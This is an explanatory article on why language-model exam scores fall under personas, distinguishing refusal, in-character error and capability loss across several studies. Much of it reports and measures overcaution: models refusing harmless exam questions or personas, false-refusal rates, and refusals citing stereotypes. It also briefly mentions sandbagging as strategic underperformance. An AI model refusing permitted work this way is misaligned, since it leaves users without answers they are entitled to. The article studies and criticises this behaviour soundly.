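# Refusal, role-play or lost ability: what lower scores mean when a language model is given a persona

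## What can a lower score under a persona mean?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further so that its continuations read like the replies of a helpful assistant. Users can change how it replies by default by giving it a persona, which is an identity such as a physics teacher, a lifelong Republican or a primary school student. Companies and researchers use personas to build tutors and game characters, to rehearse difficult conversations, and to stand in for human subjects in social experiments.

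Researchers have also given exams to models with personas, and some personas lower the score even where the identity has no bearing on the subject. For example, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) reported in *Bias Runs Deep* that science scores fell sharply for "a religious person". An exam score counts right answers but doesn't show why the others are wrong or missing. The model may have declined to answer, given the wrong answer its character would give, or reasoned worse than it does without the persona. The last explanation would be the most surprising and the hardest to establish.

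### Setting the persona and marking the test

Chat models generally take their input in two parts. The system prompt holds instructions for the whole conversation, and the user prompt holds the current task. The persona normally goes into the system prompt and the exam question into the user prompt.

What a lower score means depends partly on how the persona is worded. The plainest version in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus* (Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues, 2026) is the single sentence "You are a kindergarten student." That leaves open whether the model should imitate only the child's voice or the child's ignorance as well. Gupta and colleagues used three instructions, one of which removes this ambiguity by requiring responses that "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Read literally, that instruction calls for some wrong answers, at least when the character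 would not know the right ones.

Researchers need a neutral baseline to measure a drop in score. They can give the same model the same questions with no persona, or with an uninformative one such as "a human". Gupta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two.

A persona prompt adds a sentence or two to the text a model processes, but it does not change the model's weights. These are the billions of numbers that store what the model learned in training, and they stay fixed during use. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares system prompts with further training, which does change the weights. In its experiments with historical characters, prompting changed what the models asserted far more than how they internally represented truth.

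The exam is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The widely used MMLU consists of four-option questions on subjects from abstract algebra to professional law. Researchers typically prompt the model to show its work and end with a set phrase followed by the letter of its chosen answer. A short program then searches the response for that phrase, extracts the letter and compares it with the answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions where the letters match.

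Studies differ in how they score a response when the program finds no answer letter. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 four-option questions and answers the other 60, getting 42 right. Sarapat and colleagues give a missing answer zero, so the model would score 42 percent. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unreadable responses from the calculation, and treating refusals the same way would give 70 percent. *ABCD* (2026) substitutes a random option, which would add about ten correct answers and give about 52 percent. A 28-point drop under the first rule can therefore disappear under the second, even though the responses are the same. Some studies guard against this problem. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, ran the analysis both with refusals counted as missing and with refusals counted as incorrect, and the grader in *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) has a "Not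 Attempted" category in addition to correct and incorrect.

Besides the final letter, researchers can examine a model's written reasoning and its hidden states. Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the steps a model writes before its answer, either because the prompt asks for them or because it learned to do so in training. Hidden states are the long lists of numbers that a model holds at each layer and word position while it processes text, and it computes its next word from them. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways of getting an answer out of a model. A researcher can query the model by looking at the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, or train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the hidden states. The two methods sometimes disagree, for several reasons besides anything like deception.

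### One question, five responses

Take an invented exam question.

> A shop raises the price of a coat by 20 percent, then lowers the new price by 20 percent. Compared with the original price, the final price is (A) 4 percent lower, (B) the same, (C) 4 percent higher, (D) 20 percent lower.

With no persona, the model writes: "Suppose the coat costs 100. After the rise it costs 120. Twenty percent of 120 is 24, and 120 minus 24 is 96. The answer is (A)." The answer is correct and scores one point.

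Now the system prompt says that the model is a primary school student. The model might refuse, saying, "We haven't done percentages yet, so I can't answer this one." Or it could make an error in character, saying, "It goes up 20 and then down 20, so it's back where it started! The answer is (B)." Suppose the model would have chosen (A) with the persona still in place if the prompt had made clear that only correctness mattered.

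A third possibility is that the model tries to answer correctly and fails, as in "Say the coat costs 100. Then it costs 120. Twenty percent of 120 is 16, so it goes down to 104. The answer is (C)." Suppose the model keeps making slips like this with the persona, however firmly the prompt asks for the right answer, and seldom makes them without it.

All three responses score zero, and reading them may not reveal why. The (B) response sounds like a child, but many adults sincerely make the same mistake, and a model could fake an arithmetic slip as easily as a naive remark. We know the causes here only because the example is invented, whereas a researcher with real transcripts has to find them out.

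A correct answer can also score zero because of its format. The model might write, "You pay 96 instead of 100, so the coat got four percent cheaper!" This is right, but a program looking for a letter will not find one. Sarapat and colleagues accept only a bare letter inside a box as the final answer, so "(A)" scores zero, just as "IDK" does. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows that the same output can pass or fail depending on the extraction method. In one example, a stray formatting command around the final answer caused a program to miss it.

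These losses can be large. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) compared pattern-based scoring with a judgment of whether each answer was correct in substance, across 36 models and 15 tasks. On multiple-choice questions, the pattern-based method lowered the measured accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points and that of Gemma-3 12B by 0.1 points. Almost all of the Qwen loss came from answers that the program extracted but failed to match to the key. The experiment did not involve personas, but a persona changes how a model writes, and a model playing a chatty child may well omit the required closing phrase more often than a default assistant does. Scoring errors that mainly affect the persona look like a persona effect, while errors that affect the persona and the baseline equally leave the comparison roughly intact.

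### Refusal, in-character error and capability loss

A refusal is a response that gives no answer. The model may decline the question, decline the persona, or say in character that it cannot answer. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) records cases where models declined the persona. In one, a model would not introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping. In another, a model declined a persona that it treated as contradictory.

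Some papers call refusal abstention. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the subject by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum that includes partial cases, where a model says it cannot answer and then guesses. Anyone counting refusals needs a rule for these partial cases. The simplest is to count any reply that ends up naming an option as an attempt, however much it hedges. A reply that goes off topic is harder to classify. Wen and colleagues would class it as a failure to follow instructions and leave it out of the abstention count.

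An in-character error is a wrong answer that the model gives because the character would give it, although the model could answer correctly in the same context. If the model could not have answered correctly with the persona in place, the error does not count as in-character, even if the character would have made it too.

A model that errs in character does so "on purpose" only in the sense that the role explains the wrong answer and the model could have given the right one. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a dialogue system has no literal beliefs or intentions, though it can play characters who have them. They separate three sources of falsehood: a system can make things up, state an error that its weights encode (the counterpart of a person speaking in good faith), or play a deceptive character (the counterpart of a deliberate lie).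 The schoolchild with the coat fits none of the three very well, since the child is sincere and the weights contain what is needed for the right answer. In-character error also differs from sandbagging because it serves only the portrayal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes sandbagging as models strategically underrepresenting their abilities where that may be in their interests.

Capability loss is a fall in how often the model can work out the right answer under the persona, even when it is trying to. "Trying" is again shorthand, and means that the model's output is aimed at the correct answer rather than at imitating the character. The word "loss" can also mislead, because the persona leaves the weights unchanged and deletes no knowledge. The same model will solve the coat problem again once the persona sentence is removed.

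This kind of loss is possible because everything a model writes, including its reasoning, depends on the text before it. A persona might lead the model to write out fewer steps, or to work like people who calculate carelessly. A model that imitates bad reasoning closely enough may then fail to find the right answer.

An average score can also hide whether a model has lost the ability to do some tasks or has become unreliable at tasks it can still do. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), which is about software agents and not personas, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model that at first solves nine out of ten tasks on every attempt. In one variant, it later solves six tasks every time and the other four never. In the other, it still solves nine tasks at least once in four attempts, but none of them all four times. Both count as capability loss under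 the definition above, and telling them apart requires repeated attempts at the same question.

### Why accuracy cannot identify the cause

A simple formula shows how the three explanations combine:

S = (1 − r)(1 − e)c

S is the score, with missing answers counted as zero. The refusal rate r is the share of all questions that get no answer. Of the questions the model answers, e is the share it answers wrongly on purpose, in the limited sense just given. The model tries to answer the remaining questions correctly, and c is its accuracy on them.

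Suppose a model scores 0.70 at the neutral baseline, where it refuses nothing and doesn't role-play, so r and e are both zero and c is 0.70. Under a persona, its score falls to 0.42. Each row below gives one way this could happen.

| What changes | r | e | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| In-character error only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Capability loss only | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
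| Refusal and in-character error | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The last row is one of infinitely many possible mixtures, because there are three unknowns and only one measured number. An exam with ten thousand questions would measure the 0.42 more precisely but would still not show which row is correct.

Counting refusals gives r, and dividing the score by 1 − r gives the accuracy on attempted questions, which is 0.70 in the first row and 0.42 in the second and third. The second and third rows remain indistinguishable because in both the model attempts all 100 questions and gets 58 wrong. In one row, 40 of those errors are performance and 18 are ordinary mistakes, while in the other all 58 are failures of reasoning. The answers determine only the product (1 − e)c, so separating e from c requires another kind of evidence.

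The formula simplifies by assuming that refusals fall evenly on easy and hard questions, and this assumption is quite likely to fail. Suppose the same model, which would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, refuses 40. If the refusals include all 30 questions that it would have missed, it gets the remaining 60 right and scores 0.60. If they all fall on questions that it would have answered correctly, it scores 0.30. The same refusal rate can therefore lower the score by 10 points or by 40. Accuracy on attempted questions also changes, from 1.00 in the first case to 0.50 in the second, although the model's ability is the same in both. Comparing the persona and baseline only on questions attempted under both reduces this problem.

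Guessing causes a smaller complication. In one prompt, Sarapat and colleagues told the model to pick an option at random whenever a question lay beyond its character. A model that did this on 40 questions out of 100, with four options each, would get about ten right by luck. The expected score is then 0.52, and some of the apparent ability in c is luck.

The score is also multiplied by (1 − u), where u is the share of attempts that the scoring program cannot read or match. If u is 0.40 and everything else stays at the baseline, the score is again 0.42, even though the model's ability and effort are unchanged. This explanation is the easiest to rule out, because someone only has to read a sample of the responses that scored zero.

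### The character who says "I don't know"

The definitions are hard to apply when the character's honest reply would be that it does not know. Sarapat and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, the persona of a kindergarten student and asked which of four expressions is a factor of x⁴ − x³ − 11x² + 5x + 30. With the plain persona sentence, the model tested the options by substitution, found the right one and gave it in a cheerful, childish voice. This is leakage, where a model in role shows skill that its character should lack. In a second version of the prompt, they forbade any knowledge beyond the role and wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it, including a statement that it would not try if the question was beyond its role. The model then wrote that the question was too hard and chose no option.

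The second response is a refusal because it contains no answer. It is also good role-play, since a five-year-old would say much the same. A response can be both because refusal describes what it contains, while role-play describes why the model produced it. This response counts only toward r because e covers only attempted questions, so the formula does not count the lost point twice.

The drawback of this convention is that r combines different kinds of refusal. A model may decline because its safety training led it to treat the persona as offensive, or because it is staying in character as a child who has not learned percentages. A careful researcher would record the stated reason for each refusal as well as the total. A refused question also provides no evidence about c. The model could factor the polynomial as a kindergartener under the plain prompt, but because it refused under the stricter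 prompt, we can't tell whether it still could.

A zero can also be a good or bad result, depending on the persona. Sarapat and colleagues want low accuracy on questions above the character's school level, so they count the kindergartener's "too hard for me" as a success. If a model playing "a religious person" gave the same answer to a physics question, it would be expressing a stereotype.

### What depends on the answer

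Claims of bias depend most directly on why the score fell. If a model told to be religious replies that faith leaves no room for physics, the prejudice is visible in the response, and developers can look for it and train against it. If the model silently picks wrong answers because it associates the persona with ignorance, the prejudice is just as real, but no single response shows it. Capability loss would be a different problem, in which the mention of religion disrupts the reasoning itself, and removing refusals would not fix it. A bias finding that rests mainly on refusals in older models may also not carry over to newer ones. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 15 personas on 16 models and found that personas affected refusal less in more capable models.

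People who use models to simulate human beings have partly the opposite preferences. A simulated pupil for trainee teachers should make the mistakes a real pupil would make. The (B) answer to the coat question is useful because it contains a misconception that a teacher can address, while trainees would learn little about how children think of percentages from the botched multiplication in the (C) answer. Two simulated classes with the same average mark could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for training teachers.

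Some readers will also be reminded of stereotype threat in people. *How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) cites the best-known example, a 1999 study by Spencer and colleagues in which women did worse on difficult mathematics tests when the experimenters made gender differences relevant. The usual interpretation is that the women were trying to do well and the situation hindered them. Capability loss in a language model would be a parallel, but declining the test or playing a character who fails it would not. Even with capability loss, the similarity would be in the pattern of scores, since accuracy figures are not evidence that the mechanism is the same.

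## How much of the drop is refusal?

Refusals are the easiest cause of a lower score to spot, because the model usually states that it will not or cannot answer. The main attempt to count them under personas is still a 2023 experiment by Gupta and colleagues, published in 2024. Its models are long out of date, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest.

### The 2023 experiment

Gupta and colleagues worked mainly with the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. They gave it 19 personas covering disability, religion, race, gender and political affiliation, such as "a physically-disabled person", "an Atheist person" and "a Donald Trump supporter". They then ran it on 24 tests with about 4,200 questions in all. Twenty-two of the tests covered MMLU subjects, one covered sports and one consisted of short programming problems.

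Three instructions introduced the personas. One was the instruction about mirroring the persona's knowledge and abilities. Another asked for answers "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and the third called it critical to stay "true to the characteristics and attributes of this role". None of them specified what a religious person knows about chemistry, so the model had to supply that itself.

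The researchers ran each of the three instructions three times and averaged the nine results. They used "Human" as the baseline persona. They extracted the chosen options by pattern matching and tested the programs by running them.

Most personas scored below the baseline. The physically disabled and religious personas did worst, with accuracy more than 35 percent lower, while "a man", "a woman" and "a Caucasian person" showed no statistically significant drop. These drops are relative, so a fall from 60 to 39 percent correct counts as 35 percent. Drops in single subjects could be much larger. The religious persona's accuracy was 69 percent below the baseline in college chemistry, and the physically disabled persona's was 64 percent below it in high school world history. The drop also varied with the instruction used. The physically disabled persona's average drop was 53 percent under one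 of the three instructions, compared with 40 percent across all three.

The other three models got a lighter test, with 12 personas, one instruction and a single run. All 12 personas scored significantly below the baseline on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, and 10 did on Llama-2-70B. On GPT-4-Turbo, five of the 12 (42 percent) differed significantly from the baseline. That percentage counts affected personas and does not measure how far their scores fell. Gupta and colleagues describe the overall differences on GPT-4-Turbo as minimal.

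Many of ChatGPT-3.5's failures were explicit refusals. Given the persona of a physically disabled person, it wrote that it could not "physically perform tasks such as conducting legal research", and given that of a Trump supporter, it wrote that it was not well versed in transition metals. Yet when the researchers asked it directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, it answered that it does not.

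Refusals made up 58 percent of the physically disabled persona's errors, 49 percent of the religious persona's and 35 percent of the atheist persona's. For the race, gender and political personas, the share was below 11 percent. Gupta and colleagues do not explain how they identified the refusals, and they give this breakdown only for the June version of ChatGPT-3.5. They list the original training text, the later training on human feedback, and rules that the developer applied to the output as possible sources of the refusals, but do not determine which were responsible.

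### A share of errors is not a share of the drop

Errors under a persona include questions that the model would have missed without the persona, and those contribute nothing to the drop. The 49 percent therefore does not show that refusal caused half of the religious persona's drop.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right at baseline. Under a persona, it gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong and refuses 30. Half of its 60 errors are refusals, and its score has dropped by 30 questions. How much of that drop comes from refusal depends on which questions the model refused.

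| Questions refused | Right answers lost to refusal | Right answers lost to wrong answers | Refusal's share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the baseline gets right | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| An even mix | 21 | 9 | 70% |
| Only those the baseline gets wrong | 0 | 30 | 0% |

Refusals can account for much of a drop in score even when they are a small share of errors. If a persona lowers the score on 100 questions from 70 to 67 and the model refuses three of them, refusals are only 9 percent of the 33 errors but could account for the entire drop. So refusal may have been important for the race, gender and politics personas, even though it made up under 11 percent of their errors.

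By a rough estimate, refusal would explain about 95 percent of the drop for the physically disabled persona and about 80 percent for the religious persona, the two worst personas. This assumes that the baseline was 65 percent correct, that each persona lowered this by 35 percent, and that refusals fell evenly on questions the baseline would get right and wrong. The last assumption is the weakest, since the religious persona's refusals often cited science, and science questions may be harder or easier than average. The estimate also doesn't show whether reasoning got worse, and Gupta and colleagues found gaps between personas on questions that both had answered.

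Researchers who have the individual responses can better estimate how much of the drop is refusal by checking how the baseline answered each refused question. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a related design without personas. The model first answers factual questions and may return "UNANSWERED". It then gets the refused questions again with a prompt that forces an answer. The second set of answers gives some idea of whether the model refused questions it could have answered correctly.

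### Telling the model not to refuse

If refusal caused most of the drop, telling the model to answer should recover much of the lost score. Gupta and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT-3.5 with two pairs of personas and four MMLU subjects for each pair. One prompt added the sentence "Don't refuse to answer the question." A stronger one told the model to try hard even if the question looked difficult, and said that "refusing to provide an answer is not acceptable".

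The table gives the relative gap in accuracy, in percent, between the two personas in each pair.

| Subject | No added instruction | "Don't refuse" | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Able-bodied vs physically disabled** | | | |
| High school world history | 70.6 | 65.2 | 41.9 |
| Professional law | 41.7 | 49.6 | 32.3 |
| College mathematics | 37.5 | 33.7 | 12.8 |
| College physics | 26.1 | 41.7 | 17.9 |
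| **Atheist vs religious** | | | |
| College physics | 57.7 | 57.4 | 41.9 |
| High school chemistry | 56.3 | 51.4 | 46.1 |
| Machine learning | 53.7 | 49.4 | 55.1 |
| College computer science | 43.9 | 45.4 | 41.1 |

The plain sentence barely helped. Averaged over the four subjects, the disability gap went from 44 to 48 percent and the religion gap from 53 to 51. The stronger wording cut the average disability gap to 26 percent and the religion gap to 46. Gupta and colleagues conclude that general instructions like these have little or no effect, which seems a bit too pessimistic about the stronger wording for disability. Still, some of these subjects have only about 100 questions, so individual results are noisy.

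The reason the plain sentence failed is less clear. The model may have kept refusing, especially as the same prompt told it that staying true to the role was critical. Or it may have stopped refusing but answered the same questions wrongly, which would mean the refusals had been masking other errors. The published results for this test are accuracy gaps, which would be unchanged in both cases. A count of refusals before and after the sentence was added would have shown which explanation was right. Adding a relevant profession to the persona, as in "a physically disabled historian", shrank the gap far more than either wording.

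### What exactly the model declines

In most of its refusals in this experiment, ChatGPT-3.5 said in character that it was unable to do the task. A model can also reject the persona itself, writing something like "I cannot be a gay person, as I am an artificial intelligence", or object to the content of the task, for instance by replying that it would be inappropriate to judge whether a text is offensive.

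These refusals need different comparisons. When a model declines the persona, it gives no in-role performance to measure, so the result reflects the setup more than the exam. Models often refuse sensitive content without any persona, so only refusals above that baseline can be attributed to the persona. Claims of inability are closest to the stereotype that Gupta and colleagues were looking for, because they tie the persona's identity to a supposed lack of knowledge.

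A model that claims not to know an answer is not necessarily role-playing. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) used personas to describe the person asking the question and never told the model to adopt them. They then examined 2,000 cases where an unrelated persona had changed whether the answer was correct, and sorted the responses using a language model. In 868 cases, the model claimed to lack knowledge. In 206, it declined because the question seemed irrelevant to the user, and in 65, it refused a harmless question because of something it associated with the user's identity. Some responses could fall into several groups. For example, after reading that the user was a skilled safecracker, a model refused to name the country whose parliament is called the Vouli and lectured the user about illegal activities instead.

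In 35 of the cases, the model took on the user's identity by mistake. It answered one geography question by saying that, as an orthodontist, it knew about dentistry. Plain claims of ignorance were much more common, which suggests that just mentioning an unrelated identity can set off a refusal. A persona instruction also mentions an identity, so some of the refusals in the 2023 experiment that look like acting may have had this simpler cause.

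The effect varied widely across models. With an unrelated user persona, accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 87.6 to 60.0 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet, an early 2024 model. It stayed at 93.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025.

### Control personas and sensitive tasks

Any rewording of a prompt can change how often a model refuses, so a persona's refusal rate needs a baseline. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) used "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it written by GPT-4 as control personas. These all mean roughly the same thing, so differences in their refusal rates reflect sensitivity to wording. The study compared them with 162 ordinary personas in 12 categories, on seven models and five datasets. The datasets covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, social bias, attitude questionnaires, and tweets that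 the model had to rate for offensiveness and racism.

Luz de Araujo and Roth checked whether refusal rates varied more within each persona category, such as sexuality or profession, than among the control personas. This was true of four of the 12 categories on GPT-4 and all 12 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Refusal rates for ideologies, political figures and specific professions varied more than the control on every model. Developers probably want some of this variation, such as models refusing to play a fascist more often than a nationalist. It is harder to defend models refusing "black person" more often than any other racial persona, as five of the seven did.

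Near-synonyms sometimes produced very different refusal rates. Gemma-7B refused 28.73 percent of the time as a "black person" and 3.00 percent as an "african-american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 refused 22.82 percent of the time as the socialist Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85 percent as the far-right politician Jörg Haider. Its stated reason, that it could not respond as a real person, applies equally to both. The refusal rate for a single phrase may therefore be a poor measure of how a model treats a whole group. The 58 percent in the 2023 experiment also comes from one phrase, "a physically-disabled person", and a different wording might have given a very different figure.

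Luz de Araujo and Roth's averages mix exam questions with opinion questionnaires, where a refusal doesn't lower the score. In 2025, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues kept their tasks separate. One was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the others, the model rated the politeness or offensiveness of a text. They varied the prompt in nine ways and drew random combinations of persona and prompt for each text, because testing every combination would have been too expensive. Each model received between 30,000 and 50,000 prompts per task.

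None of the requests was harmful, so every refusal counted as a false refusal. The average refusal rate across models was 14.68 percent for offensiveness, 5.64 percent for politeness and 1.37 percent for inference. The inference task is the most like an exam, and its average comes almost entirely from two old models, Llama-2-7B, which refused 8.87 percent of the prompts, and Llama-2-13B, which refused 12.56 percent. The average for the other 14 models would be about 0.03 percent.

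Llama-2-13B refused 87.36 percent of the offensiveness prompts that mentioned a persona, but it also refused about 75 percent of those that didn't, so most of its refusals had little to do with personas. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17.27 percent with a persona and none without. The persona therefore raised the refusal rate more for Qwen1.5-32B (about 17 percentage points) than for Llama-2-13B (about 12), even though Llama-2-13B refused far more often overall.

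The personas that drew the most refusals also differed from those of 2023. "Black" and "White" ranked first and second for refusals in the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, while racial personas had accounted for few of ChatGPT-3.5's refusals on exams. This is probably because mentioning any race next to a possibly offensive text makes a model cautious. A model that declines a physics problem because its persona is religious, by contrast, is relying on a stereotype about what the persona knows.

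Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also worded their prompts differently, asking whether a given kind of person would label the text offensive ("Would a {persona} classify the following text as ..."). A model may decline to speak for a group in this way even if it would readily play one member of the group, so their refusal rates are only loosely comparable with those from prompts that tell the model to adopt an identity.

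### How to recognise a refusal

The easiest way to count refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", as both of the studies just described did. This can work well when refusals are formulaic. *UAQFact* (2025) compared phrase matching with human judgment on 3,600 answers to factual questions, many of them unanswerable, and found strong agreement.

Refusals in character are less formulaic. Gupta and colleagues print 12 refusals in their tables of examples, all beginning with "As a" or "As an" followed by the persona. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues looked for their list of phrases only at the start of a response, so their method would miss all 12. It would also miss a child persona's reply that "We haven't done percentages yet". A study that scores such responses as ordinary wrong answers will underestimate refusal and overestimate other errors.

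The same list can also produce false alarms, because it includes "no" followed by a comma or a full stop, which is a natural way to begin an answer to "Would a Black person classify this text as offensive?" For Gemma-2-9B and Qwen1.5-32B, nearly all of the refusals on the offensiveness task came from open-ended prompts, which let the model answer in sentences, and almost none came from prompts that demanded only a label. Open-ended prompts may give a model more room to decline, but they also let it write "No, a Black person would not", which the program would count as a refusal. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not check their counts against human readers. They suggest that the true rates may be slightly higher than reported, but false alarms would make the reported rates too high.

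A second language model can instead judge whether each response is a refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method with phrase matching on replies to 450 prompts, using only the replies on which its human annotators agreed. Phrase matching gave the same label as the humans for 90.0 percent of these replies, and WildGuard, a model built to classify refusals, did so for 96.3 percent. The annotators agreed with one another on 89.7 to 95.3 percent of all replies. They disagreed mainly over partial answers, which WildGuard tended to label as refusals.

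*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports an error in the same direction. Its panel of automatic judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 45 of 50 responses. The panel labelled the other five as refusals, but most of the annotators did not, so it counted 25 refusals and they counted 20. On an exam, a judge with this bias would record a refusal when a model complains in character that the question is too hard but then picks an option.

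The answer also depends on what the judge is told to look for. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions, defines abstention for its judge through expressions such as "I don't know" and objections to the question. This definition suits a model that plays a kindergartener and says it doesn't know the answer, but it fits a model that cites a policy against stereotyping much less well, and a judge might not count that reply as abstention.

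One remedy is to label separately whether the model complied and what rationale it gave. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) does this for refusals in general. Two of its authors coded 100 responses by hand and agreed completely on both labels. A model judge then matched the final human label for compliance on 95 percent of the responses, and the label for rationale on about 94 percent of the 77 in which the model had not complied. The sample is small, but it suggests that an automatic judge can sort refusals by stated reason as well as count them. The stated reason may differ from the actual cause, and anyone using such labels in a persona study would also have to validate them on responses written in character.

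### Refusals in newer models

Refusals had almost disappeared in the most recent Llama and Qwen versions that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B refused at most 0.1 percent of the prompts in any task. Gemma's second generation, however, refused more than its first. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Models from 2025 still refused more in some roles. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, play eight fictional characters. Their safety test mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, such as asking how to "kill a python script". At the start of a conversation, models refused more of the harmless requests with a persona than without one, but also complied with more of the dangerous ones. The difference was smaller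 in larger models.

After about a hundred rounds of interview questions about the character, the models refused even more of the harmless requests. Some of these refusals stayed in character. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini, playing the teenager Juno MacGuff, replied that it was not "some Disney character's personal assistant". Without the persona, it explained that Minnie lives in a fictional world and is often shown in Mickey's Toontown. A language model graded the responses, and its agreement with a human rater across all of the study's tests was only moderately high (0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

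The evidence from 2026 is mostly anecdotal. *The Chameleon's Limit* quotes refusals by HER-32B, a model trained for role-play, but gives no rate. HER-32B rejected one persona as contradictory, partly because it described an accountant who was both neurotic and disagreeable. The researchers had deliberately kept such profiles because people like that exist. Neither this study nor the one on fictional characters measured refusals on exam questions, so they can't show how often a current model would refuse the 2023 tests.

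Refusal rates have fallen in general assistants, but they may not have fallen in models built for role-play. The scoring rubric in *MOA* (2025), a method for training role-playing models, gives zero to a response that answers a question beyond the character's knowledge. The model must refuse such questions unless the task requires an answer.

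## Do scores still fall once refusals are set aside?

Refusals probably explain most of the drop for ChatGPT-3.5's two worst-scoring personas in 2023. Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the model was less accurate on the questions it did answer. They compared the accuracy of two personas at a time, using only questions that the model had answered under both.

Gupta and colleagues set refusals aside and compared scores for five pairs of personas that reflect common stereotypes: an able-bodied and a physically disabled person, an atheist and a religious person, a Jewish and a Christian person, a supporter of Barack Obama and one of Donald Trump, and a lifelong Democrat and a lifelong Republican. The gap narrowed where refusal was common, as with the two disability personas, but large gaps remained on some tests. In college mathematics, for example, the Trump supporter's accuracy was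 39 percent lower than the Obama supporter's in relative terms. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that stereotypes affect the model's reasoning as well as its willingness to answer. However, errors made in character could also produce the gap, because this comparison does not separate them from failures of reasoning.

### How reliable is the 39 percent figure?

The college mathematics test has only 99 questions. If the Obama supporter got 36 of them right, a score 39 percent lower would be 22, a difference of about 14 questions. The 39 percent figure also comes from one instruction and one run. Elsewhere, Gupta and colleagues averaged nine runs, partly because the model's scores varied even at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. They could not easily average runs here because the model refuses different questions from run to run.

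A gap of 14 questions would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance if it were the only comparison. Suppose there were 40 questions that only one of the two personas got right. A gap of 14 means that one persona got 27 of them right and the other got 13. If you tossed a fair coin 40 times, you would get a split at least that uneven about 4 percent of the time. But five pairs and 24 tests allow up to 120 comparisons. Even if no persona had any effect, four or five of those would show a gap this unlikely, and Gupta and colleagues chose this one as their example because it was large.

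Two other results in their appendix add to the doubt. The first is a list of the tests with the biggest gaps for each pair of personas, averaged over nine runs with refused questions included. The five tests listed for the Obama and Trump supporters have gaps of at least 16.9 percent, and college mathematics is not among them. The list seems to leave out gaps that were not statistically significant, so the college mathematics gap was either smaller than 16.9 percent or too uncertain to include. The second result comes from trials with reworded prompts for the two disability personas. On the same 99 questions, the able-bodied persona led by 37.5 percent with the standard prompt and by 65.8 percent when the prompt called both personas experts in the subject. When the prompt warned against stereotypes, the physically disabled persona led by 9.4 percent. Some of this may be a real effect of the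 wording, but it is hard to see why calling both personas experts would nearly double the gap.

The nine-run averages are better evidence that wrong answers increased too. The Trump supporter persona scored 49 percent below the Obama supporter persona on programming problems and 27 percent below it on moral scenarios. Each test has about 250 questions. Refusals made up less than 11 percent of the Trump supporter persona's errors overall. They could have been concentrated in these two tests, but would have to be much more common there to explain gaps this large.

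### When the persona decides which questions count

Comparing the model's accuracy under each persona on only the questions it answered would be simpler, but that figure also depends on which questions it refused. Suppose an exam has 60 easy questions, which the model gets right 90 percent of the time, and 40 hard ones, which it gets right 40 percent of the time. Under a persona, the model refuses 30 of the hard questions, but its accuracy on the easy questions and the remaining hard ones is unchanged.

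| Questions | Right at baseline | Refused under the persona | Right under the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 54 | 0 | 54 of 60 |
| 40 hard | 16 | 30 | 4 of 10 |
| All 100 | 70 | 30 | 58 of 70 |

The persona has made the model neither better nor worse at the exam, but the scores can suggest either, depending on how refusals are counted. The baseline score is 70 percent. With the persona, the model attempts 70 of the 100 questions and gets 58 right. That is 83 percent if refusals are left out and 58 percent if they count as wrong answers.

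The same distortion can hide a real loss. Suppose the persona also lowers accuracy to 80 percent on easy questions and 30 percent on hard ones. The model gets 51 of 70 attempted questions right, or 73 percent. This is still above the baseline, even though the model has become worse at both kinds of question.

Comparing scores only on the questions that both answered fixes this part of the problem. On the 70 questions that the persona attempted, the baseline also gets 58 right, so the comparison correctly shows no difference. In the second version, the persona gets 51 right and the baseline 58, so the comparison reveals the loss. It does not measure how the persona would have done on the 30 questions it refused, where it might have done just as well as the baseline or much worse.

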